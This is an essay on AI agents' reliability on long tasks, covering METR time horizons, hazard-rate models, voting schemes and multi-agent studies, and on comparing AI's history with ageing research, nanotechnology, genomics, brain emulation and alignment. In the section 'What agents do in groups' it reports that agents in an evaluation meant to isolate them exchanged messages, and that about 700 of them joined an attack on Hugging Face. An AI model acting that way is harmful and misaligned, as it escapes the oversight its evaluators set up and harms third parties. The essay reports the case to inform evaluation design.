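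METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts work as a single task only if people couldn't trivially split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

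Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent must get through every step of a task, and each minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

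0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × *T*₅₀

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, fits Ord's model badly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR originally estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success. From the 50% figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a success rate of about 94% on 27-minute tasks. (In January, METR (2026) raised the 50% figure by 11% after enlarging its set of tasks.) Earlier models' 80% horizons were also shorter than Ord's model predicts, though by a smaller margin. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons,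 while Ord's model implies about three times.

Ord had mentioned in a footnote that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and this alone could produce the gap. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task that both follow Ord's rule exactly, with a 50% horizon of 700 minutes on two thirds of the tasks and 24 minutes on the rest.

| Length of task | Success on easier kind | Success on harder kind | Success on all tasks |
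|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 97% | 46% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 75% | Almost 0% | 50% |

These made-up numbers reproduce both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5. At 27 minutes, most failures come from the harder kind of task. By 289 minutes, the agent fails nearly all of those, so its overall success rate falls more slowly after that. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, although its failure rate stays constant within each task.

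Real tasks do seem to vary this much. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when one agent attempted the same task several times in METR's data, all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If task length alone decided an agent's chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%.

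Analysts disagree about how far this variation lowers the 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) accounted for it and got 80% horizons about a tenth as long as METR's. A statistician who works with METR replied in the comments that a similar model had given horizons about twice as long as METR's.

The 80% figure is also sensitive to a few odd results. METR fits one S-shaped curve to all of an agent's results, and occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks of 2 to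 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so small changes in the results can move an 80% horizon in that range a long way. The 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 falls in that range, so it is weak evidence against Ord's model.

### Whether agents fail less as they go on

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance of success as

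exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

where *λ* sets the overall scale and *k* shows how the failure rate changes during a task. When *k* is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. A smaller *k* means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on, and a larger *k* means that it becomes more likely. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and gave up the constant rate.

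On this curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/*k*) times the 50% horizon. With a *k* of 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure of 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower *k*, closer to that of humans, and was puzzled when the estimate resembled those for other agents.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this kind of curve can't settle the question. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve could come equally well from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, as in the table above, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

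Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of a short task with a single run of a longer one. Two runs of a one-hour task contain two first hours, while one run of a two-hour task contains a first hour and a second hour. If the second hour is as risky as the first, the two short runs should both succeed as often as the long run does, and if it is riskier, the long run should succeed less often. The comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths.

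In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the strongest models in the newer data, two runs of the same task both succeeded about as often as a single run of a task roughly 1.4 times as long. If the failure rate were constant, the longer task would have been twice as long, so the rate appears to rise. But when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing, the evidence for a rise disappeared. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for longer, which can't be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length.

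An engineer who wants to divide a task needs to know which way the rate goes. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a task. The engineer cuts the task into four equal parts and gives each to a fresh agent, and all four must succeed. If handing over the work costs nothing, the chance of success is 0.5^(4^(1 − *k*)):

| Failure rate during a task | *k* | One agent | Four fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|
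| Falls | 0.6 | 50% | 30% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 84% |

Dividing a task does harm when the rate falls, because every fresh agent starts at its riskiest point, and makes no difference by itself when the rate is constant. But division also lets the engineer check each part before the next one starts, which can help whatever the value of *k*.

### A million steps without an error

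Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took this to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that the General Problem Solver could solve in a small version. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time has almost no chance of finishing, with a probability below 10^−4500.

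Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate job. Several agents answered each job, and the system accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead of any other. The system also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

*LEAD* (2026), which tests the same approach on this puzzle and on another called Checkers Jumping, points out that isolating the moves also keeps errors from building up in an agent's working notes, because the agent sees only the current position.

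The voting explains most of the reliability. Suppose every vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes happen to agree with one another, which is the worst case. An answer needs a lead of three votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer three ahead, such as wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the right answer three ahead. The original has three more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less likely than its mirror image by a factor of 99³. Every losing sequence has a mirror image like this, so the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. For a lead of *k* votes (a different *k* from Hamilton's), the chance of getting one move right is

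1 / (1 + (1/99)^*k*)

and raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the puzzle.

| Lead required | Average votes per move | Wrong moves expected | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 10,500 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more work and nearly triples the chance of success. This gain depends on the copies making errors independently, but copies of one model have the same training, so they can make the same errors, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If most copies misread ten positions in the same way, voting will choose the wrong move at nearly all ten, however large the required lead. The perfect result suggests that the puzzle contained few or no such positions.

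Like the watchmaker Hora, Meyerson and his co-authors also knew the right way to divide the task before they started. The rules define what a move is. The next agent can get everything it needs from the position of the disks, and a correct move never has to be changed later. Although the moves have to happen in order, the puzzle resembles METR's thousand maths problems more than its example of debugging. On most projects, somebody has to find the parts first. If they choose the wrong ones, voting will make the agents more reliable on each part, but the parts still won't fit together.

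### When extra agents help

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of group in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time, a group with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each action changed the options for the next, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. When the total amount of computation is fixed, messages between agents leave less of it for the task.

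The study also estimated how much groups of agents amplify errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for agents that worked independently without checking one another, and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator. These figures probably measure how mistakes spread inside a group rather than how often tasks fail. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so a group could fail 17.2 times as often only if a single agent failed on fewer than 6% of tasks.

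The losses on planning seem to conflict with the Towers of Hanoi result, because the moves in that puzzle are also strictly sequential. The results may differ because of how much one agent has to tell the next. A short list of which disk is on which peg describes the puzzle completely, whereas a half-finished plan includes reasons, rejected options and guesses about what will happen later. An agent that receives only a summary of the plan has to work some of that out again.

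*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) studies a similar problem in simulated research teams. Each team makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. AI can advise on some choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on others, such as how to recruit patients. When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the choices it covered were fairly independent of the rest and the teams used it in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar, mediocre strategies. Advice that took account of a team's other choices helped in many more conditions.

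The simulation draws the links between choices at random, so it can't show how separable real research is. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that organisations often create separability through standards, protocols and an agreed division of labour. A field that looks indivisible to outsiders may therefore become easier to divide once its members agree on interfaces.

### Projects and tasks

In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman argues that large software projects don't divide cleanly, however good agents become at single tasks. A programmer who finishes one part of a project also learns something about the problem, and many small lessons may eventually lead the programmer to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does that part and then loses its memory, the lesson is lost. In a design structure matrix, such learning would mean that doing the tasks changes the dependencies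 between them.

Newman and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, and could keep the whole system in their heads. His later company, Scalyr, spent roughly 100 person-years on software for searching huge volumes of computer records. Its engineers had to spot patterns in months of faults so that one change could prevent a whole category of them. After losing its largest customer, the company had to choose a new direction and plan several years of work around it. Newman says the habits that worked on the small project would often have got in the way on the large one. He therefore doubts that an agent able to manage a project of one person-year will soon be able to manage one of a hundred.

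He also extended METR's trend. Going from two-hour tasks to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings, which would end around 2035 at seven months per doubling, or in the early 2030s at four. Horizons have since doubled faster than every seven months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. But Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while tasks at work are often connected to others. Faster progress on METR's tasks therefore doesn't answer Newman's objection.

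A reader who does research on language models replied to Newman that AI research is easier to divide into smaller tasks than software engineering. In this reader's experience, an average project takes three or four months, major ones rarely take more than nine, and the few longer ones are highly decomposable. The reader expected that AI could automate medium-sized research projects by 2028.

The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a hard case for Newman. One engineer supervised AI agents that ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully, so the engineer must have relied heavily on other ways of checking the work.

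But a port leaves out much of what Newman considers difficult. The old program already defines what each part should do and how the parts connect, and anyone can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. People did most of the learning when they wrote the original. The port is good evidence that agents can carry out a very large project when it is already divided into parts, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun.

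Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to the reader's claim in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be hard to satisfy about their own subject. Still, the engineering was separable enough from the rest of the research for agents to do it.

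A second METR measurement used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The work divides about as neatly as research can. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps, and every contributor can see at once whether a change helped. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to improve an already very fast version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain, so they would have achieved about 4% with the same budget.

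METR's interviews with two leading contributors suggest why division didn't help the agents more. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The speedrun makes it easy to test an idea separately and add it to the others, but someone still has to think of a good one. Its maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

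*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes newer models and tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some work that a computer can check. But when METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

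On this evidence, the reader is right that much of laboratory research can be divided, and agents can already do a large share of the engineering. Newman's objection holds better for the remaining part, which is deciding what question to ask and what would count as an answer. That decision affects every other part, so if it is wrong, the finished engineering has to be redone.

### What agents do in groups

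The voting arithmetic depends on agents acting independently, as does any evaluation that runs many agents at once and treats each as a separate trial. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was meant to isolate them from one another. METR reported in August that the agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

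Tests of single agents could not have shown that this would happen, because they can measure how often an agent does something forbidden when it is alone, but not how it responds to messages from other agents. If one agent in a thousand would begin an attack by itself, then about one in a group of 1,200 independent agents would do so, and the chance that 700 would is practically zero. The individual rate no longer predicts the total once agents can influence one another.

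The count alone doesn't prove that the behaviour spread from agent to agent. Copies of one model with the same task might each have acted this way independently, in which case a test of a single agent could have detected the behaviour. The messages make it more likely that at least some of the behaviour came from agents influencing each other.

Testing agents in small groups would be better than testing them alone, but it could still miss behaviour that appears only when many agents take part.

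## Judging other programmes by AI's record

Nobody can run a programme to cure ageing, or to build things from single molecules, hundreds of times and count the failures, as researchers can with a task for AI agents. Outsiders who wonder whether such a programme will go the way of early AI have only a plan, perhaps a few finished parts, and the arguments of specialists. Five questions make the comparison more specific:

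1. Can people test each part by itself?
2. Do they know how the parts affect one another?
3. Would finishing the parts achieve the goal?
4. Does the remaining work need ideas that nobody has had yet?
5. Can the whole fail even though every part works?

The answers give reasons for judging that a programme does or doesn't resemble early AI, and the reference class problem makes that judgement unavoidable. The answers don't give a probability of success.

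### AI in 1956

By the summer of 1956 Newell, Simon and Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in logic, and anyone could check its proofs. So people could test some parts of AI separately, but they had no such test for abstraction or creativity. The Dartmouth plan also didn't describe how its topics would affect one another.

Finishing the parts of AI would not have finished the whole. The Dartmouth proposal never claimed that its seven topics added up to a mind, and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. The work also turned out to need new ideas, such as a practical way to train networks with many layers. And the whole could fail even when its parts worked. A program with a perfect dictionary and a perfect grammar can still misread Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" by taking "pen" to mean a writing pen instead of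 a playpen.

Early AI therefore does badly on all five questions, but that judgement relies partly on hindsight. A careful outsider in 1956 could have noticed the missing tests and the missing links, but nobody could have known how many new ideas the work would take. People assessing a newer programme face much the same uncertainty about how many new ideas it will need.

### Ageing research

De Grey calls his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. A statement of it in MIT Technology Review starts from the observation that the chemistry of life produces toxins. The body can't repair all the damage they do, and what remains builds up until it causes disease. Metabolism and disease are both very complicated, so the plan leaves them alone and repairs the damage in between. Healthy twenty-year-olds don't have this damage, so the body presumably doesn't need it, and doctors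 could repeat the repairs whenever more built up. The statement sorts the damage into seven kinds:

- loss of cells
- cells that resist dying when they should
- cells that multiply too much, as in cancer
- junk inside cells
- junk between cells
- stiffening of tissue
- defects in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy

In this plan, damage acts as an interface between metabolism and disease. If the interface is a good one, a team can repair stiff arteries without understanding what made them stiff or all the effects of stiffness.

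In *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, Warner, Anderson and colleagues (2005), 28 scientists who study the biology of ageing, dismissed the plan as unrealistic. According to senescence.info, they also worried that it would draw money away from more promising research. De Grey (2005) replied in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* that Lord Kelvin had called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible in 1895, and that his own critics, like Kelvin, had forgotten how much engineering differs from science. The example supports him less than it seems to, because Otto Lilienthal was already flying gliders in 1895, and Kelvin could have seen an important part of the aeroplane working.

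In 2006, Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues made more specific criticisms in *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*. They argued that the list of damage leaves things out, including DNA mutations that don't cause cancer. De Grey had cited research to justify leaving these out, but the researchers he cited thought such mutations probably contributed to ageing.

They also expected the repairs to interfere with the rest of the body. To prevent cancer, de Grey proposed deleting genes that let cells rebuild their telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Once their telomeres had shortened to human length, mice without one of these genes died younger and developed some cancers more often.

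Another objection was that de Grey had set no intermediate goals. He planned to judge success by whether mice lived longer, which takes three or four years to find out. Estep and colleagues complained that if the mice died at the usual age, nobody would learn much about why.

In July 2005 the magazine Technology Review announced a $20,000 prize for critics who could show that SENS was unworthy of learned debate (Bionity, *De Grey Technology Review controversy*). The judges gave their decision a year later, and nobody won. Estep (2006) pointed out in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* that it is extremely difficult to show that an untested plan is wrong. The critics' failure to win is therefore poor evidence that the plan works.

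De Grey's replies were more modest than some of his promises. *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (de Grey, 2006) argues that critics overestimated the difficulty. *Is SENS a farrago?* (de Grey, 2006) describes the repairs as comprehensive but open to gradual refinement. On this view, the initial list of repairs can be incomplete if the first repairs keep people alive long enough for researchers to find what is missing.

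Some rough arithmetic shows when this would work. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Suppose that each kind of damage adds separately to that risk, and that the repairs permanently remove a fixed share of it. The remaining risk has to keep doubling before it reaches its old level:

| Share of the risk removed | Doublings needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 8 years |
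| Seven eighths | 3 | 24 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 53 years |

An incomplete list could therefore still gain people decades if what it leaves out is small. If it leaves out something responsible for half the risk, even perfectly repairing everything on the list gains only eight years.

John Wentworth, who has written about both ageing and AI, points out that it is hard to check whether a list of causes is complete. If one is missing, researchers find out only after they have fixed all the others and people still fall ill. Someone who instead traces a single disease back to its origin can check each step, often with existing data.

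Wentworth's example is senescent cells, damaged cells that stop dividing but don't die, which were on de Grey's original list. Wentworth argues that the body replaces these cells within days or weeks, so they can't be what builds up over decades, and something else must be producing more of them as people age. If doctors removed the cells without treating that cause, patients would need larger and larger doses of the treatment.

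Experiments on mice suggest that senescent cells are worth removing, but that they are connected to other processes in ways the SENS list of damage doesn't show. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic cleared many of these cells from ageing mice, which then lived about a quarter longer. In 2020 another group removed cells with the same chemical marker and found that some of them had a useful function in the liver. The body didn't replace those cells, and the mice developed scar tissue. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a 2025 paper comparing SENS with a rival classification of damage, describes ageing as the result of multiple interconnected processes.

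The dates in de Grey's plan have not held up. Estep and colleagues quote his forecast that every part should work in mice within ten years, and that getting them to work in humans might take only another ten. Twenty years after they quoted it, neither has happened. De Grey had also bet that by October 2005 someone working with cells in a dish would have moved the genes for all 13 proteins made in mitochondria to the safer nucleus. By 2016, a team his foundation supported had done this for two.

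A shortage of money explains some of this. From 2012 to 2018 the SENS Research Foundation spent roughly three to five million dollars a year, and de Grey thought it could use 50 to 100 million. But he expected that much money to make the work only two or three times as fast, so by his own estimate the bet would still have failed.

### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's programme would build large objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010. Drexler said he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would get through a series of challenges. He then gave his usual answer, that major applications within fifteen years would not be surprising.

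He was right to separate the two calculations, because an engineer can work out how fast a gear will turn without having any way to make it. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides compared discussing Drexler's machines to discussing car production in a world without lathes, drill presses or welders.

The best-known dispute about the programme was with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Baum (2003) introduces their letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had argued that a machine could not pick up and place single atoms as needed, because its fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring whole molecules together, as enzymes do.

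Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes need water, he said, and nothing that works in water can build a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler replied that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry the molecules, and holding them in the right positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this was far too crude. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He expected position alone to control very few reactions.

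Chemists can test that claim one reaction at a time. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, so at least one such reaction works. But such work is slow. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* recounts that IBM researchers took 22 hours to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name, at four degrees above absolute zero.

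Drexler's target is very far from this. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists his proposed specifications, which include assembling a kilogram in less than 10,000 seconds with devices that each perform over a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation placed one atom, at a million a second, the factory would need

5 × 10^25 / (10^4 × 10^6) = 5 × 10^15

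devices working at once. Even if they made only one mistake in every million million operations, each kilogram would contain fifty million million mistakes. Drexler expects redundancy to deal with errors, as it does in computers. That should work for scattered faults, but less well for a cause that affects many devices together, such as a slight change in temperature.

The experts GiveWell consulted in 2015 disagreed about how long the work would take. Drexler thought a lack of agreement on feasibility and method was holding it up, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such a factory. The links between its parts have therefore been worked out only in theory.

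Drexler's own account makes it hard to call the programme divisible. He told Smalley that uncoordinated science projects could never achieve it, and that people would have to design the parts to work as an integrated whole. If they did, finishing the parts would more or less finish the factory. But the other parts depend on the earliest one, a tool that makes many useful reactions happen reliably, and that tool still doesn't exist.

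### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early, for slightly less than the planned $3 billion.

The work divided unusually well. Laboratories copied the DNA in pieces of about 150,000 letters, worked out the order of the pieces, and shared them out. Each laboratory broke its pieces into random fragments, read about 500 letters from each, and used a computer to join fragments whose ends overlapped. If the readings cover a piece *c* times over on average, the share of it that they miss is

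*e*^(−*c*)

so reading everything eight times misses about 0.03%, or 50 letters in a piece. Technicians could then go back and fill the gaps. A laboratory in Cambridge didn't need to know what one in St Louis was finding, except where their pieces met, and there the overlapping letters had to match.

The researchers also began with a working method, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Most of the later progress came from making it faster and cheaper, which Armstrong and colleagues would call grind.

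Even so, the "complete" sequence was missing about 8% of the genome. Around half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, and when a repeat is longer than a fragment, the overlaps no longer show where the fragment belongs. A computer can then put correctly read fragments together in the wrong order. Researchers finished the missing parts in 2022, after companies developed machines that read much longer stretches of DNA.

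Medical progress was slower. When President Clinton announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the project, expected a complete transformation of treatment in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Treatment of most common diseases has not been transformed, though there have been successes. In 2003 researchers linked a gene called *PCSK9* to very high cholesterol, and by 2015 doctors could prescribe drugs that block its protein.

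The genome sequence was a list of parts, and it gave little information about how those parts were linked to most diseases. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people found more than 12,000 places in the genome associated with height alone, most with tiny effects. Knowing the cause of a disease isn't always enough to treat it. Vernon Ingram found the change in haemoglobin behind sickle-cell disease in the 1950s, but regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in late 2023. A drug can also act on exactly the right protein and still harm a patient, because that protein has other functions elsewhere in the body.

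A sceptic who in 1990 had judged the Human Genome Project by AI's record would have been badly wrong about the sequencing but mostly right about the medical promises. Clinton and Collins were talking about one project, but its success depended on two goals that differ greatly in how easily they can be broken into parts.

### Brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what the brain does. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published a roadmap that divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. Researchers would need to know only how the brain's small components behave and connect, not how the brain as a whole thinks. They could make most of the progress by steadily improving existing tools.

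The plan depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's explicit assumption that detail below some level can safely be ignored. This is close to Simon's idea that parts affect one another only in an aggregate way. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know where that level was. They estimated that a model with simple electrical neurons would need about 10^18 calculations a second, and one that included the chemistry inside cells would need about 10^25, ten million times as many.

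The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a reassessment of the field since the roadmap, covers three kinds of work: recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and building models that run. Mapping has gone much as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, but better microscopes and software can speed up the mapping.

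Models built from such maps have had some success. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues modelled the fly's brain by giving every neuron the same simple rule and connecting the neurons as the map shows. Their model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar.

The evidence from a much smaller animal, the worm *C. elegans*, is less encouraging. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since 1986, but they still can't reproduce the worm's full behaviour from the diagram. In 2023 a group at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no mapped connection with.

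So the roadmap's claim about steady work holds up well for mapping but is doubtful for the step from a map to a model. Researchers may need a new way to infer how strongly and how quickly each connection acts, which a picture of a dead brain doesn't directly show. Slight errors in connection strength can also make simulated neurons all fall silent or all fire at once, even if each neuron behaves normally on its own.

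| Programme | Can people test parts alone? | Do they know the links? | Would the parts achieve the goal? | Are new ideas needed? | Can the whole fail when parts work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 1956 | Some | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SENS | Some, slowly | Few | Only if the list is nearly complete | For several parts | Yes |
| Molecular manufacturing | Single reactions | On paper | If designed together | Yes, for the first tool | Yes |
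| Genome sequencing | Yes | Yes, except at repeats | Yes | Few | At repeats |
| Medicine from the genome | Some | Few | No | Often | Yes |
| Brain emulation | Mapping, yes; models, partly | Wiring, but not all signals | If the level of detail is right | Probably, for the models | Yes |

### What AI's record adds

On these answers, SENS and molecular manufacturing resemble early AI closely enough that AI's missed dates should lower confidence in their predicted dates. The same is partly true of brain emulation. AI's record is most useful here as a reminder that a good demonstration, such as SHRDLU's, can be a long way from the whole ability. Extending a mouse's life by a quarter, or bonding one molecule to one atom, should raise hopes for that part of the programme much more than for the date when the whole will be finished.

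AI's record can also make forecasts for other programmes too optimistic. An AI researcher whose program failed could change it and run it again the next morning, whereas researchers testing how treatments affect the lifespan of mice can fit only five or six successive rounds into twenty years. If the parts of two programmes are equally interdependent, the programme with slower tests will probably take longer. A medical programme could therefore resemble early AI on all five questions and still take longer than AI did.

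AI disappointed people for decades before its recent rapid progress, so its record no longer supports inferring that a late programme will never succeed. This helps de Grey and Drexler answer anyone who says their goals are impossible, but it doesn't support any particular date for achieving them.

Another programme might advance in the same way if it met the conditions that training needs, such as a measure of error for the whole system, many examples, and attempts that take little time or money. Genome sequencing had a similar measure of error, since every laboratory could check its readings. Ageing research mostly lacks one. Some researchers hope to use *epigenetic clocks*, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, instead of waiting to see who lives longer. The hope is reasonable, but a treatment might lower the clock's estimate without lengthening anyone's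 life, and checking that requires the slow experiments the clock was meant to replace.

AI can speed up some of these programmes directly. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had well over 100,000 known structures to learn from and a clear measure of success. Designed proteins are one of the materials Drexler would use for his first machines. Software that learns from examples already traces most of the neurons in brain maps, though people still correct it. In both cases AI has helped with a well-defined part of the work. It would have far fewer examples from which to learn how a whole body responds to seven repairs at once.

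### What AI safety resembles

People also make the comparison in reverse, using older programmes to judge how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Much of the discussion is about *alignment*, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, even when the systems become more capable than people. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult this might be, with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly.

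*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to put numbers on the scale by counting years of work. Its author had AI models make the estimates:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Together with the range for work so far, this implies a total of between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. The low end falls within the range for steam engines, and the high end is less than a tenth of the work on Apollo. But the total depends mostly on the guess, which nobody has a good way to check. The estimates of work so far are also uncertain. Two AI models, asked to count the same thing, gave some ranges that didn't overlap.

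The table also shows that Olah's scale measures different things at its two ends. P versus NP has taken far less work than Apollo, but it comes later because nobody knows which idea would solve it. From steam engines to Apollo, the difficulty is mostly the amount of work, and beyond Apollo it is mostly the need for insight. The post's author doubts that alignment lies that far along. Most safety work, in aviation for example, means adding precautions and fixing faults until the result is safe enough. The author accepts, though, that some necessary precaution may depend on knowledge nobody has yet, as safe steam engines depended on thermodynamics.

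Counting years of work leaves out whether people can learn from their failures. Boilers exploded for two centuries, and engineers improved them after each disaster. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers of an AI system much more capable than people might not get a second attempt. Its example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Earlier steam engines pumped water from mines and didn't need brakes, so no amount of experience with them would have revealed the problem.

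Readers objected that this changes what Olah's label means. One wrote that if alignment is only as hard as a steam engine, then presumably developers don't have to get everything right the first time. They will train many smaller systems before the largest one, and can correct faults as they appear. This is a good reply if new faults appear gradually, but the fault in Cugnot's brakes did not.

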